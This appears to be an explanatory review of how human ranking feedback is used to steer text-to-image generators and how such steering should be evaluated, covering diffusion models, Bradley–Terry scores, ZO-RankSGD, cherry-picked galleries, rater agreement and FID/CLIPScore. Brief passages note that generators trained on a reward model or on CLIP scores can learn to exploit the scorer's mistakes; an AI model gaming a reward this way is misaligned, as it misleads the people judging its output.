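# Evaluating whether human ranking feedback improves text-to-image generators

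## Image generators, human comparisons and what is being measured

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Generators learn mainly by imitating large collections of captioned pictures, and a good imitation may still not be what a user wants. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that a technically plausible image can miss details of the prompt or the style the user wanted.

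One way to improve a text-to-image generator is to show people several images for the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and use the answers to change what the generator produces. This process, called steering, can involve searching for a better single image or retraining the model. Its success also depends on what people prefer, so human comparisons are usually used both to steer the generator and to test whether the steering worked.

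### From noise to image

Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models, dominate current text-to-image generation. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the diffusion method its standard form. Training begins by spoiling real images. The program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The weight ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t goes from 1 to 1,000, so the picture is slightly grainy at first and unrecognisable by the end. A neural network receives the noisy picture and t, and predicts the noise ε. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

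Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in its input, and the program removes a small part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but many later experiments use about 40.

Running this process on full-size pictures is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved it into a compressed space. An encoder turns each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the diffusion model works only on latents. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four channels, a 512-by-512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. A text encoder converts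 the words into a list of vectors, and at every denoising step each part of the latent draws on the vectors most relevant to it.

Flow models replace the noising formula with a straight line between image and noise, z_t = (1 − σ_t) · z₀ + σ_t · ε, and the network predicts the direction from image to noise, ε − z₀. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX work this way (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*). The difference from diffusion models is modest. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng et al., 2026) attributes it mainly to the choice of path and of the quantity that the network predicts. Both kinds of model allow an estimate of the finished image from any intermediate step, so a scorer can judge an image before it is finished.

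An integer called the seed initializes the random number generator that produces the starting noise, or latent noise. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the program produces essentially the same image. A new seed produces different starting noise, which can change the layout and much else. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) switched seeds partway through generation and found no visible effect, which suggested that the initial noise caused the differences. The test used DDIM, a sampler that normally adds no fresh noise during generation, so it is weak evidence about samplers that do. The paper then tested 1,024 seeds on 22,512 prompts with two models, generating about 46 million images, and found that some seeds were better than others across prompts. The best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. FID measures the statistical distance between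 generated and real images, and lower is better.

Seeds also affect how well the image matches the prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts for four objects of a given kind against various backgrounds. Seed 50 generally did better than seed 23, which often squeezed the objects into a tiny area or failed to show them properly. These models are old and newer ones may be less erratic, but when an evaluator compares one image from each of two generators, the result still depends partly on the seeds.

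### Ratings, pairs and rankings

A rating is a grade for a single image. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), raters graded each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity. However, one person's 5 may be another's 4. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because raters only choose the better of two images for the same prompt, but they don't show how much better it is.

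A ranking orders three or more images for the same prompt. After the grading, Xu and colleagues had raters drag between four and nine images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. A full ranking of k images without ties contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. If a rater orders four images b, a, c, d, the six pairs are b over a, b over c, b over d, a over c, a over d and c over d. Nine images would give 36 pairs, but five slots of two force at least four ties, which leaves at most 32. The team obtained 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, or about 15 per prompt.

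Ranking four images is an efficient way to collect six pairwise comparisons, but they provide less information than six separate judgements. Six independent choices between two images have 64 possible outcomes, whereas four images have only 24 possible orders. Once a rater has put b above a and a above c, for example, b must rank above c. The six comparisons also share a rater and a prompt, so a rater who misreads the prompt may make all of them unreliable.

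To ensure independence, the proofs in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) use only pairs that have no item in common, which leaves two pairs from a ranking of four and four from a ranking of nine. Dependence between pairs also causes problems in practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a scorer for text on rankings of four to nine answers, and it overfit in a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example.

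### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo scores

To get from wins and losses to a scale, most work in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each image a score s and lets the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose image A has a score of 1.2, B 0.4 and C 0. A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, so the model predicts that raters will choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69% of the time. The same formula gives 60% for B over C and 77% for A over C. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these predictions. In practice, the analyst starts with the wins and losses and uses a computer to find the scores that make them most probable. The scores can be for single images or whole generators.

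Elo scores, familiar from chess, express the same model on a scale where a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry difference by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points, so the gap of 0.8 between A and B becomes 139 points. The preference margin, δ, is the distance between the true win rate and 50%.

| True win rate | Margin δ (percentage points) | Bradley–Terry difference | Elo difference |
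|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 55% | 5 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 25 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90.9% | 40.9 | 2.30 | 400 |

A generator that trails by 35 Elo points on a leaderboard still wins 45 comparisons in 100. Distinguishing a one-percentage-point difference in win rate from chance takes thousands of judgements.

The model scores everything on a single scale, so if raters as a group favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores will fit. That could happen if each pairing draws attention to a different fault. The basic formula also doesn't account for ties.

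The Plackett–Luce model extends this approach to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best of all the images, then the best of those left, and so on. At each choice, an image's chance of being picked is proportional to e^s. The probability of the order A, B, C above is 3.32/5.81 × 1.49/2.49, or about 34%.

With these scores, if separate raters judged the three pairs independently, their answers would form a contradictory cycle about 19% of the time. A ranking without ties never produces such a cycle, because its pairs are dependent. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) shows that if the Plackett–Luce model holds, treating all the pairs as separate Bradley–Terry contests still recovers the right scores, given enough data. But this approach ignores the dependence among pairs, so an error margin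 based on the raw number of pairs will generally be too narrow.

### Where the judgements can act

Judgements can guide an image generator during generation, without changing the model's weights. A person or an automatic scorer judges some candidates, and the program uses the result to search for a better starting noise, prompt or path through the denoising steps. The obvious baseline for any such search is best-of-N, which means generating N images from different seeds and keeping the preferred one. Best-of-N involves no steering, but it can still do well. When Xu and colleagues had their scorer pick from sets of 9, 25 or 64 images, its picks beat random ones in 77.1% of comparisons on average. A search method that generates 64 images to find a good one ought to produce a better image than best-of-64 does.

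Another approach is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score meant to predict what people would prefer. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. For each judged pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the model scores the winner 0.8 higher than the loser, and 1.17 if it scores the loser 0.8 higher. Developers then adjust the generator's weights so that its images score higher, often with a separate penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. Reward models are useful because they can score millions of images that nobody has looked at. But they make mistakes, and a generator trained to raise the score can learn to exploit them.

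Developers can also train the generator directly on the judgements. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Liu and colleagues explain that this is harder for diffusion models because calculating the exact probability of an image would require a sum over every denoising path that leads to it. Diffusion-DPO, the version for images, instead compares how well the generator and the frozen copy reverse the noise at randomly chosen steps. There is no separate scorer to exploit, but the generator depends heavily on which images people happened to compare.

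### What an evaluation can ask

The basic question is whether people prefer the steered model to the original model it was built from. A comparison with another company's model cannot answer this, because the two models will differ in many ways besides the steering. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the steered model's image. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If raters choose the steered model 45 times and the original 35 times, and call 20 ties, the win rate is 45% with ties counted as failures, 55% with each tie split equally, and 56% with ties left out.

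The choice of images affects how generators compare. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators, they first selected the best of ten images from each generator for every prompt. This is a fair test of what users could get if they generated several images and kept the best, but a weaker test of the first image they will see. It also favours a generator that is usually mediocre but occasionally excellent.

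The choice of prompts can matter just as much. The same team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods and tested the results on 466 prompts from real users. Their method won 58.8% of comparisons with the original model. A rival method, which weights training images by their reward, won only 39.5%, although its inventors had reported an improvement. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier work's prompts, which were simple constructed combinations of colours, numbers, backgrounds and objects. This is plausible, but Xu and colleagues also ran the rival method themselves, with their own reward model, which may explain some of the difference.

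On 778 pairs, Xu and colleagues found that two of their hired annotators agreed 65.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. A win rate is thus an average over people who often disagree, and a different group might give a different one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of steering for text, calls using the same group for training and testing "perilous". Success shows that the model has learned to please those raters, and it may have done so by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

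Raters also need to know what they are judging. Faithfulness is how well an image shows what the prompt asks for. If the prompt is "a cat dressed as Napoleon Bonaparte" and the image has no cat, it is unfaithful, however well drawn. Many papers call this quality "text-image alignment", which can be confused with alignment with human preferences. Fidelity is how realistic an image is and how free it is of visible faults, such as a second horn on a unicorn. Aesthetic appeal is a separate quality, though the instructions for *ImageReward* include it in fidelity.

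An overall preference mixes all of these, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Xu and colleagues told their raters that fidelity and harmlessness should in most cases outweigh faithfulness, except where one image clearly matched the text better and was only slightly worse otherwise. A reward model trained on those rankings learns the same rule. A steered generator can therefore be preferred overall while getting worse at following prompts, and an evaluator who asks raters only for their overall choice will miss the decline.

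Retraining a generator on human feedback costs more up front than best-of-N but less per request. The *ImageReward* annotation took two months, with inspectors checking every item, before any training of a generator began. Best-of-N needs no training, but every request requires generating N images and choosing among them. Suppose that retraining costs as much as generating a million images and does as well as best-of-64. Leaving aside the cost of choosing, retraining recovers its cost after about 16,000 requests, since each one saves 63 images. A popular service would soon reach that number, but a person who wants one good picture would do better to generate the 64.

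## Steering one image at a time: a theorem, simulations and selected examples

Instead of choosing the best of 64 random images, someone who wants one good picture could rank a few and let a program use the ranking to choose better candidates for the next round. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) proposed a method of this kind, ZO-RankSGD, in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, and Tang and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The method searches for a better latent noise without changing the generator's weights. The paper supports it with a theorem, simulations and a handful of improved images. These three kinds of evidence differ greatly in how much they show about whether the method works for people.

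### From a ranking to a direction

Let x be the latent noise and f(x) the user's dissatisfaction with the image it produces. The program has to find an x with a low f(x), but the user can't reliably score their dissatisfaction. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the user as a ranking oracle, which only ranks images. An (m, k) ranking oracle receives m images and returns the best k in order. A (10, 10) oracle sorts ten images from best to worst, and a (100, 1) oracle picks the best of a hundred. A pairwise comparison uses a (2, 1) oracle.

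In each round, the program draws m random perturbations ξ₁, …, ξ_m, generates an image from each x + μξ_i, and asks the user for a ranking. The number μ controls how different the images look. The program then lists every comparison that the ranking implies, as a graph with an arrow from each better image to each worse one. If the user names the top three of five images in order, the graph has nine arrows out of a possible ten, because only the two unranked images remain uncompared. The estimated direction is the average over all E arrows:

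g = (1/E) · Σ (ξ_worse − ξ_better)

This vector points from better images towards worse ones, so the program takes a step of size η the other way:

x_new = x − ηg

For a full ranking, the sum reduces to one weight per image. If a user ranks four images b, a, c, d, the new starting point is x + (η/6)(3ξ_b + ξ_a − ξ_c − 3ξ_d). The starting point moves towards the favourite and equally strongly away from the image in last place.

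The program can't evaluate f, so it can't calculate how large a step to take or check whether the last one helped. Tang and colleagues solve both problems with a line search. The program generates images at several distances along the estimated direction and shows them beside the current image, and the user picks the best. If the user picks the current image, none of the steps helped.

### Sorting ten images or picking one from a hundred

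Because the perturbations are random, so is much of the estimate. Tang and colleagues bound the average squared length of g by

2d/E + (N/E²) · M₂ + M₁

Here d is the number of coordinates in x, and N counts the pairs of arrows that share an image, with each pair counting twice. M₁ and M₂ depend on f, and neither exceeds 2d. The middle term reflects the dependence between comparisons from the same ranking, since two comparisons that share an image also share its random perturbation. Both counts follow from m and k:

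E = km − k(k + 1)/2

N = m²k + mk² − k³ + k² − 4mk + 2k

| What the user does | Images shown | Comparisons (E) | N | N/E² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts all of 6 | 6 | 15 | 120 | 0.53 |
| Sorts all of 10 | 10 | 45 | 720 | 0.36 |
| Picks the best of 100 | 100 | 99 | 9,702 | 0.99 |

Picking the best of 100 gives more than twice as many comparisons as sorting ten, but N/E² is nearly three times as large. With M₂ at its maximum of 2d, the first two terms add up to 0.76d for sorting ten and 2.00d for picking from 100. N/E² is larger for the single pick because all 99 comparisons involve the winning image, so any accidental features of its perturbation carry over into the estimate. Sorting spreads the weight over many perturbations, whose accidental features partly cancel. Showing more images doesn't help, because N/E² for a single pick equals (m − 2)/(m − 1), which rises toward 1 as m grows.

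The bound exaggerates the difference, though, because the best of 100 images is usually further along the right direction than the best of ten. If f slopes evenly around x, picking the best of 100 makes the useful part of the estimate about 2.2 times as long as sorting ten does, and the random part about 2.5 times as long. Sorting ten therefore still gives a slightly better direction, and it needs a tenth of the images. The (10, 10) oracle also beat the (100, 1) oracle in simulations by Tang and colleagues, who do not say which task is less tiring for a person.

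### Simulations without people

For most of their experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced the user with a computer that ranked points by the true value of f. They used two standard test functions of 100 variables, a simple bowl and the Rosenbrock function, which has a curved valley that slows many search methods. Every method could query 15 points per round, and the team tuned each method's settings separately.

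ZO-RankSGD beat three other methods: SCOBO, which uses pairwise comparisons; GLD-Fast, which uses only the best point in each round; and CMA-ES, a popular heuristic that also works from rankings. It did about as well as ZO-SGD, which receives exact values of f, so rankings were nearly as useful as exact values on these functions. The results were similar with 10,000 variables, although the team left out CMA-ES there because it would have had to update a 10,000-by-10,000 table of numbers.

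The team also used ZO-RankSGD to control simulated robots in three tasks, adjusting between 18 and 108 parameters. The computer ranked five attempts at a time by their total reward. ZO-RankSGD beat CMA-ES on all three tasks and again performed about as well as ZO-SGD. Each ranking of five attempts implies ten comparisons, which are not independent of one another. The results for SCOBO, which used independent comparisons, give a rough idea of how useful dependent ones are. ZO-RankSGD did better with its ten comparisons than SCOBO did with four, but worse than SCOBO did with ten, which required 11 attempts.

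Real users make mistakes, so the team also added random noise to f before ranking the points. With this noise, ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as ZO-SGD, and better on the Rosenbrock function. These simulations are good evidence that the algorithm can optimize a fixed mathematical objective over many rounds. They don't show whether a person's taste in images behaves like such an objective, or whether 10 or 20 rounds are enough.

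### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns the gradient of f, which measures how steeply dissatisfaction changes as x changes. Suppose that f is smooth and can't fall below some minimum, and that every ranking is correct. With suitable settings, after T rounds the smallest gradient that the program has passed through is, on average, of order

√(d/T)

As T grows, the program therefore passes closer to a stationary point, where small changes to x barely change f. That point may not give the best image. It could give only the best among mediocre images nearby, or f could be flat there for some other reason. Progress is also slow, since halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

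The size of d matters a lot. Tang and colleagues describe the latent noise as a low-dimensional vector that needs only a few rounds of feedback. Their appendix lists its size as 64 × 3 × 3, or 576 numbers, but the usual Stable Diffusion latent for a 512-by-512 image is 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers. After 20 rounds, √(d/T) is 5.4 for the smaller size and 29 for the larger. These values have no absolute meaning because the theorem omits constants that depend on f, but reducing the larger value to 1 would take 16,384 rounds.

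One ranking reveals little in a space this large. Suppose f is bowl-shaped and the user sorts six images perfectly. In 16,384 dimensions, the estimated direction would typically be about 89 degrees away from the best one, where 90 degrees would mean no information. Even with an ideal step size, each ranking would reduce f by about 0.03%, or 0.5% after 20 rankings. With 576 dimensions, 20 rankings would reduce it by about 14%. People's preferences may be easier to satisfy than this example suggests. If a user mainly cares whether the hand has five fingers, many different changes to the noise might fix it. The theorem provides no evidence for this, however, because it depends on the images and on what people want.

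The image experiments also differ from the theorem in other ways:

- The theorem assumes rankings without errors, and Tang and colleagues leave noisy rankings to future work.
- The theory favours a very small μ, but a user can't rank images that look identical. The team's rule was to make μ as small as possible while people could still see a difference.
- The theorem covers the basic algorithm with a fixed step size. For images, the team used a modified version that keeps the best image found so far.

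Later theory has dealt with some kinds of noise. Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, analyses a simpler method that steps towards the best quarter of the candidates and away from the worst quarter. It works when f fluctuates at random between rounds, as long as the same fluctuation applies to every candidate in a ranking. This could describe a user whose standards shift from one round to the next, but not one who misjudges one image out of six.

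Ye also objects that ZO-RankSGD's comparison graph takes a lot of computation to process. This objection is weak, because the appendix by Tang and colleagues shows that the same direction can be computed as a weighted sum, without a graph. The number of queries is a more serious problem, and Ye's method doesn't solve it. The method needs on the order of d/ε² queries to bring the gradient below ε, the same dependence on d as in the result for ZO-RankSGD. In a companion paper on error-free rankings, Ye (2025) finds that using the worst candidates as well as the best makes the search almost twice as fast, but the number of queries is still roughly proportional to d. So even with better theory, these methods need to be tested on real users.

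### The images

Tang and colleagues ran the image experiments with Stable Diffusion and a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the same x always gives the same picture. They took prompts from a web page that lists "the best 100" for Stable Diffusion. For each example, they generated images from several seeds and selected one as the starting point. They ranked the images themselves, looking at six per round for 10 to 20 rounds, and chose the number of rounds based on their experience with the process.

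For comparison, they ran the same search for 50 rounds with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, in place of a person. The paper's main figure shows a few starting images beside the versions steered by people and by CLIP. In one example, human feedback produced more accurate fingers and eyes. In another, it added the orange juice that the prompt had asked for. CLIP sometimes made the image worse. The appendix shows more such examples. Tang and colleagues conclude that their method can "significantly enhance the detail of generated images" after a few rounds.

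The examples look better, but the same people invented the method, ranked the images, decided when to stop and chose what to print. The paper doesn't report a win rate, how many prompts the team tried or how often the search failed. The comparison with CLIP is also biased towards human feedback, because the team used its own taste to steer one set of images and then to judge both. A CLIP score is a fairly crude measure of quality, so beating it is weak evidence about how the method compares with simply generating more images.

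The modified algorithm includes the best image from each ranking among the candidates for the line search, and it always lets the user keep the current image. A user who chooses consistently can therefore never end up with an image they like less than the one they started with. This is sensible for someone who wants a good picture, but it means the result could improve even if the estimated direction were random, because the user would still be looking at dozens of variations and keeping the best.

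### What a gallery can show

A gallery of examples can show that an effect is possible, but not how often it occurs. If the original image has six fingers on each hand and the steered image has five, the search has improved the hands at least once. Examples can also show what kind of change to expect, such as better details rather than a new composition.

Suppose a gallery contains three prompts and the steered image is better every time. If steering had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the probability of three wins would be 1/8. This would be weak evidence even if the researchers had chosen the prompts at random in advance. A method that wins only 37% of the time in the long run would win all three comparisons about once in 20 attempts.

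If the researchers choose the examples afterwards, the result means much less. A method with no effect will win about ten of 20 comparisons by luck, and the researchers can print any three of those wins. The chance of at least three wins is over 99.9%. Even a method that makes the image worse on 80% of prompts will win at least three of 20 comparisons about 79% of the time. Researchers can select examples this way without being dishonest, because people naturally pick clear and attractive examples for a paper. Readers can't tell from those examples how many attempts the researchers made.

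Some papers are open about this. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which introduced Google's generator Parti, labels its most impressive images "cherry picked". It also describes a less obvious kind of selection called "growing the cherry tree", in which someone looks at the images a prompt produces and keeps rewriting the prompt until it reliably gives good ones. The finished prompt looks like an ordinary request even though it was found by trial and error.

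The Parti paper illustrates the process with a complicated prompt about a sloth and a van. At each stage it shows the best and worst of the eight images that an automatic scorer ranked highest. When all the details are included, the best image of one version is technically correct, although the van is outside the picture, and the worst is "a confused mess". Showing both is much more informative than showing only successes. The paper also has a section on failures, but those examples are selected too, and the scorer ranked many of them low.

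A count in the same section shows how misleading one image can be. For the prompt "ten red apples", the eight top-ranked images in one batch contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. Only one of the eight was correct, but a gallery could print that image and give the impression that Parti can count to ten.

### A fair test

A fair test of interactive steering should use a random sample of prompts from real users. The researchers should fix the sample and the number of rounds in advance, and report the result for every prompt. Users who had no part in developing the method should do the steering. Other people should compare the final images without knowing which method produced each one. The test needs more prompts if it has to detect a smaller advantage.

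*Maestro* (2025), a paper about automatic prompt improvement, gives instructions for a blind comparison. Raters see the prompt and two images, which a computer places left and right at random. They must choose one image, at random if they can't see a difference. Random choices push the win rate towards 50%. If raters can't separate 30% of the pairs and the new method wins 60% of the rest, its measured win rate will be 57%.

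The test also needs best-of-N as a control, with N equal to the number of images the user sees during steering. With six images per round, 10 to 20 rounds of ZO-RankSGD mean looking at 60 to 120 images, some of them repeats. Comparing the steered image only with the starting image ignores this extra choice. Suppose steering only supplied new random images. If the starting image is the best of four and the user then sees 60 more, the best of all 64 will be one of the later images with probability 60/64, so the final image would beat the starting image on about 94% of prompts. The figure for ZO-RankSGD would be different because its candidates resemble one another, but the comparison has the same flaw.

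Best-of-N should be hard to beat when good images are common. If 5% of random images are good enough, the chance that a batch of 100 contains at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only one in 1,000 is good enough, the chance falls to 9.5%, and a method that builds on partial successes has much more room to improve on best-of-N. A test that uses only easy prompts could miss this advantage, while a test on very hard prompts could exaggerate how useful steering is to most people.

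Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, tested an automatic method against this kind of control. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, criticises an image and proposes corrections, and an image editor makes them. The control is best-of-N, with the same vision-language model choosing the image. On ConceptMix, a test of prompts that combine several requirements, both methods could make 16 calls per prompt to the generator, Qwen-Image, or the editor.

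The results fit the idea that steering helps most when good images are rare. For the hardest prompts, which combined seven concepts, best-of-16 satisfied every requirement 49.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a mixture of refinement and parallel generation. For the simplest prompts, the figures were 92.8% and 96.5%. Jaiswal and colleagues also showed people pairs of images for 150 randomly selected prompts, in random order, and people preferred the refined image 58.7% of the time. If each prompt produced one verdict, that is 88 wins and 62 losses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 67%. The budget doesn't count the extra criticism, so the comparison slightly favors refinement. More importantly, the feedback came from a model, so the experiment is a good template for testing human feedback but doesn't measure its value.

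### Interactive search with real users

More recent interactive steering methods tend to avoid much of the problem with thousands of dimensions by searching a smaller space. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, consider a user who has a particular image in mind, such as the street where she grew up, and can't get closer to it by changing the prompt. Their method, MultiBO, shows her several images, and she selects any that come close. A statistical model uses her choices to estimate how satisfied she would be with other images and to select which ones to show next. The search adjusts a few parameters that distort the generator's internal representation of the image, instead of the whole latent noise.

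Rajagopalan and colleagues allow for about 50 questions per image. In their experiment, a person chose a target image and a similar starting image. Thirty outside volunteers then judged whether MultiBO or one of five rival methods produced the final image closest to the target, and MultiBO did best. The explicit target is a good feature of this design because without one, outside raters can say which image they prefer but can't know what the user wanted, and the user will probably recognise the image they helped to make.

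The choice of baselines is less convincing. Some used human feedback, but others relied on reward models trained on people's general preferences. Those models have no information about which image a particular user has in mind, so beating them doesn't show that MultiBO uses feedback well. The baselines that also received feedback are the stronger comparison. At four images per question, a user would see 200 images over 50 questions, so the natural control would be best-of-200.

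*FocusGen* (2026) accounts for the number of images more directly. Its software agents stand in for users, criticising an image and refining it up to four times. Participants then chose their favourite from the original and the refined versions. With four refined images and one original, random choice would favour a refined image 80% of the time, so the researchers used a baseline adjusted for the number of images in each session. Participants still chose refined images more often than chance (χ² = 5.20 with 106 observations, p < 0.05). If every session had offered all four refinements, this result would correspond to participants choosing a refined image about 89% of the time, nine percentage points above chance.

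This result suggests that refinement helps, but it doesn't show that knowing the user's preferences helps, because any competent criticism might improve the image. *FocusGen* identifies two missing controls that could settle the question: refining images with another participant's profile and refining them with a generic critic. A similar control would work well for ZO-RankSGD. The program could collect a user's rankings but calculate its steps from someone else's, or from shuffled ones, while still letting the user keep the best image. If the results were just as good, the user's rankings would add nothing beyond the chance to see more images.

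*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a system that asks users visual questions and adds their answers to the prompt. In one session, six rounds of generation turned a short description into a 160-word prompt, eight times as detailed as the original. But across users, engagement gradually fell as the rounds went on. Average results for people who complete 20 rounds may therefore overstate the benefit for everyone who starts, so a fair test should include those who give up.

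Using choices people have already made may avoid most of this work. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Hu (2026) describes each user's taste as a weighted combination of a few shared qualities, and estimates the weights from the user's past comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting score guides a generator without changing the generator's own weights. The score correctly predicted about 77% of comparisons held out of the fitting. Each new image requires no extra effort from the user, but the user depends on a score that picks the wrong image in almost a quarter of comparisons.

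## Studies of how people are asked to judge images

The result of a comparison between two generators depends on who judges the images, what question they answer and which prompts the researchers use. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues measured several of these effects and proposed a standard protocol. They first surveyed 37 papers on image generators, mostly from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used only automatic measures. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 reported the number of images, 11 the number of raters and only four the number of ratings per image. None reported how well the raters agreed.

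A reader needs the number of ratings per image to tell whether 300 judgements cover 300 images or 100 images with three ratings each. A reader also needs a measure of agreement between raters, because a 60% win rate could mean a clear improvement that careless raters often missed or a slight one that careful raters noticed.

### Wording and agreement

The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

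α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole study. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, and 0 if two ratings of the same image differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

Otani and colleagues tried two versions of their questions on 200 captioned images, half photographs and half from Stable Diffusion. In the first version, raters graded general quality (fidelity) and match with the caption (faithfulness) on five-point scales with conventional labels. In the second, they judged fidelity by whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and the faithfulness labels were more precise about how much of the caption the image matched. With the second version, agreement between raters (alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for faithfulness.

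The concrete labels probably helped raters agree, but the fidelity question also changed from how good an image is to whether it looks real. The second question is narrower, so raters may have agreed more because they were judging something simpler. A generator that makes beautiful illustrations would do badly on it.

Alpha also depends on how much the images differ. If half the images are photographs, alpha will be well above zero even if raters agree only that photographs look more real than generated images. In the main experiment, which included photographs, alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for faithfulness. On PartiPrompts, a set of test prompts without photographs, it was 0.21 and 0.40. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, it was 0.13 and 0.19. Otani and colleagues attribute the low DrawBench figures to the prompts, which include rare words and misspellings. That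 is plausible, but the lack of photographs probably contributed, especially for fidelity. A steered generator and its original usually produce similar images, so alpha may be low even with careful raters.

### Choosing the raters

The team hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and repeated the pilot with different entry requirements. These included a good work record, defined as more than 5,000 completed tasks with at least 99% approved, and "Masters" status, which Amazon gives to workers it considers reliable.

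| Requirements for adult raters | α, fidelity | α, faithfulness | Median seconds per task | Mean fidelity, Stable Diffusion | Mean fidelity, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work record | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Good record, English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Good record, English-speaking country, short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

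The fastest group rated photographs only 0.97 points higher than Stable Diffusion images, about half the 1.93-point difference in the Masters' ratings. Careless raters can therefore hide much of a real difference, and requiring a good work record does little to exclude them. The short test improved agreement on faithfulness, but the team chose the Masters because the test left so few eligible raters that collecting ratings took much longer.

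Amazon doesn't explain clearly how it awards that status, and other platforms don't have it. *SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for judging manipulated images, criticises the lack of attention checks, such as questions with obvious answers that reveal who isn't looking. An earlier version, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), adds that announcing the entry requirements encourages people to lie about meeting them.

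### Where FID and CLIPScore went wrong

For the main experiment, Otani and colleagues took 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Four generators produced an image for each caption, and three people rated each image and the original photograph, for a total of 15,000 ratings. At $0.05 each, the ratings cost $750 before any platform fees. The work took 148 raters 30 hours. The median time per rating was 18 seconds, which works out to pay of about $10 an hour.

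The team compared the ratings with two automatic measures: FID for fidelity, and CLIPScore, which uses the CLIP model, for faithfulness.

| Source of images | Fidelity (people) | FID (lower is better) | Faithfulness (people) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
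| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |

CogView2 had the best FID of the four generators, but people ranked it third for fidelity. GLIDE had the worst FID, but people ranked it second. FID and human judgments ordered only three of the six pairs of generators the same way, as many as expected by chance. Otani and colleagues noticed that CogView2's images had more visible faults, such as irregular textures, which FID did not capture.

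CLIPScore did better on the six pairs, but it scored LAFITE above both Stable Diffusion and the photographs, while people gave LAFITE 3.73 for faithfulness and the photographs 4.78. LAFITE's training used CLIP to score its images, so its high CLIPScore may show only that it had learned to make images that CLIP scores highly. Stable Diffusion also beat the photographs on CLIPScore without such training, so the measure couldn't show how far Stable Diffusion's images fell short of the photographs.

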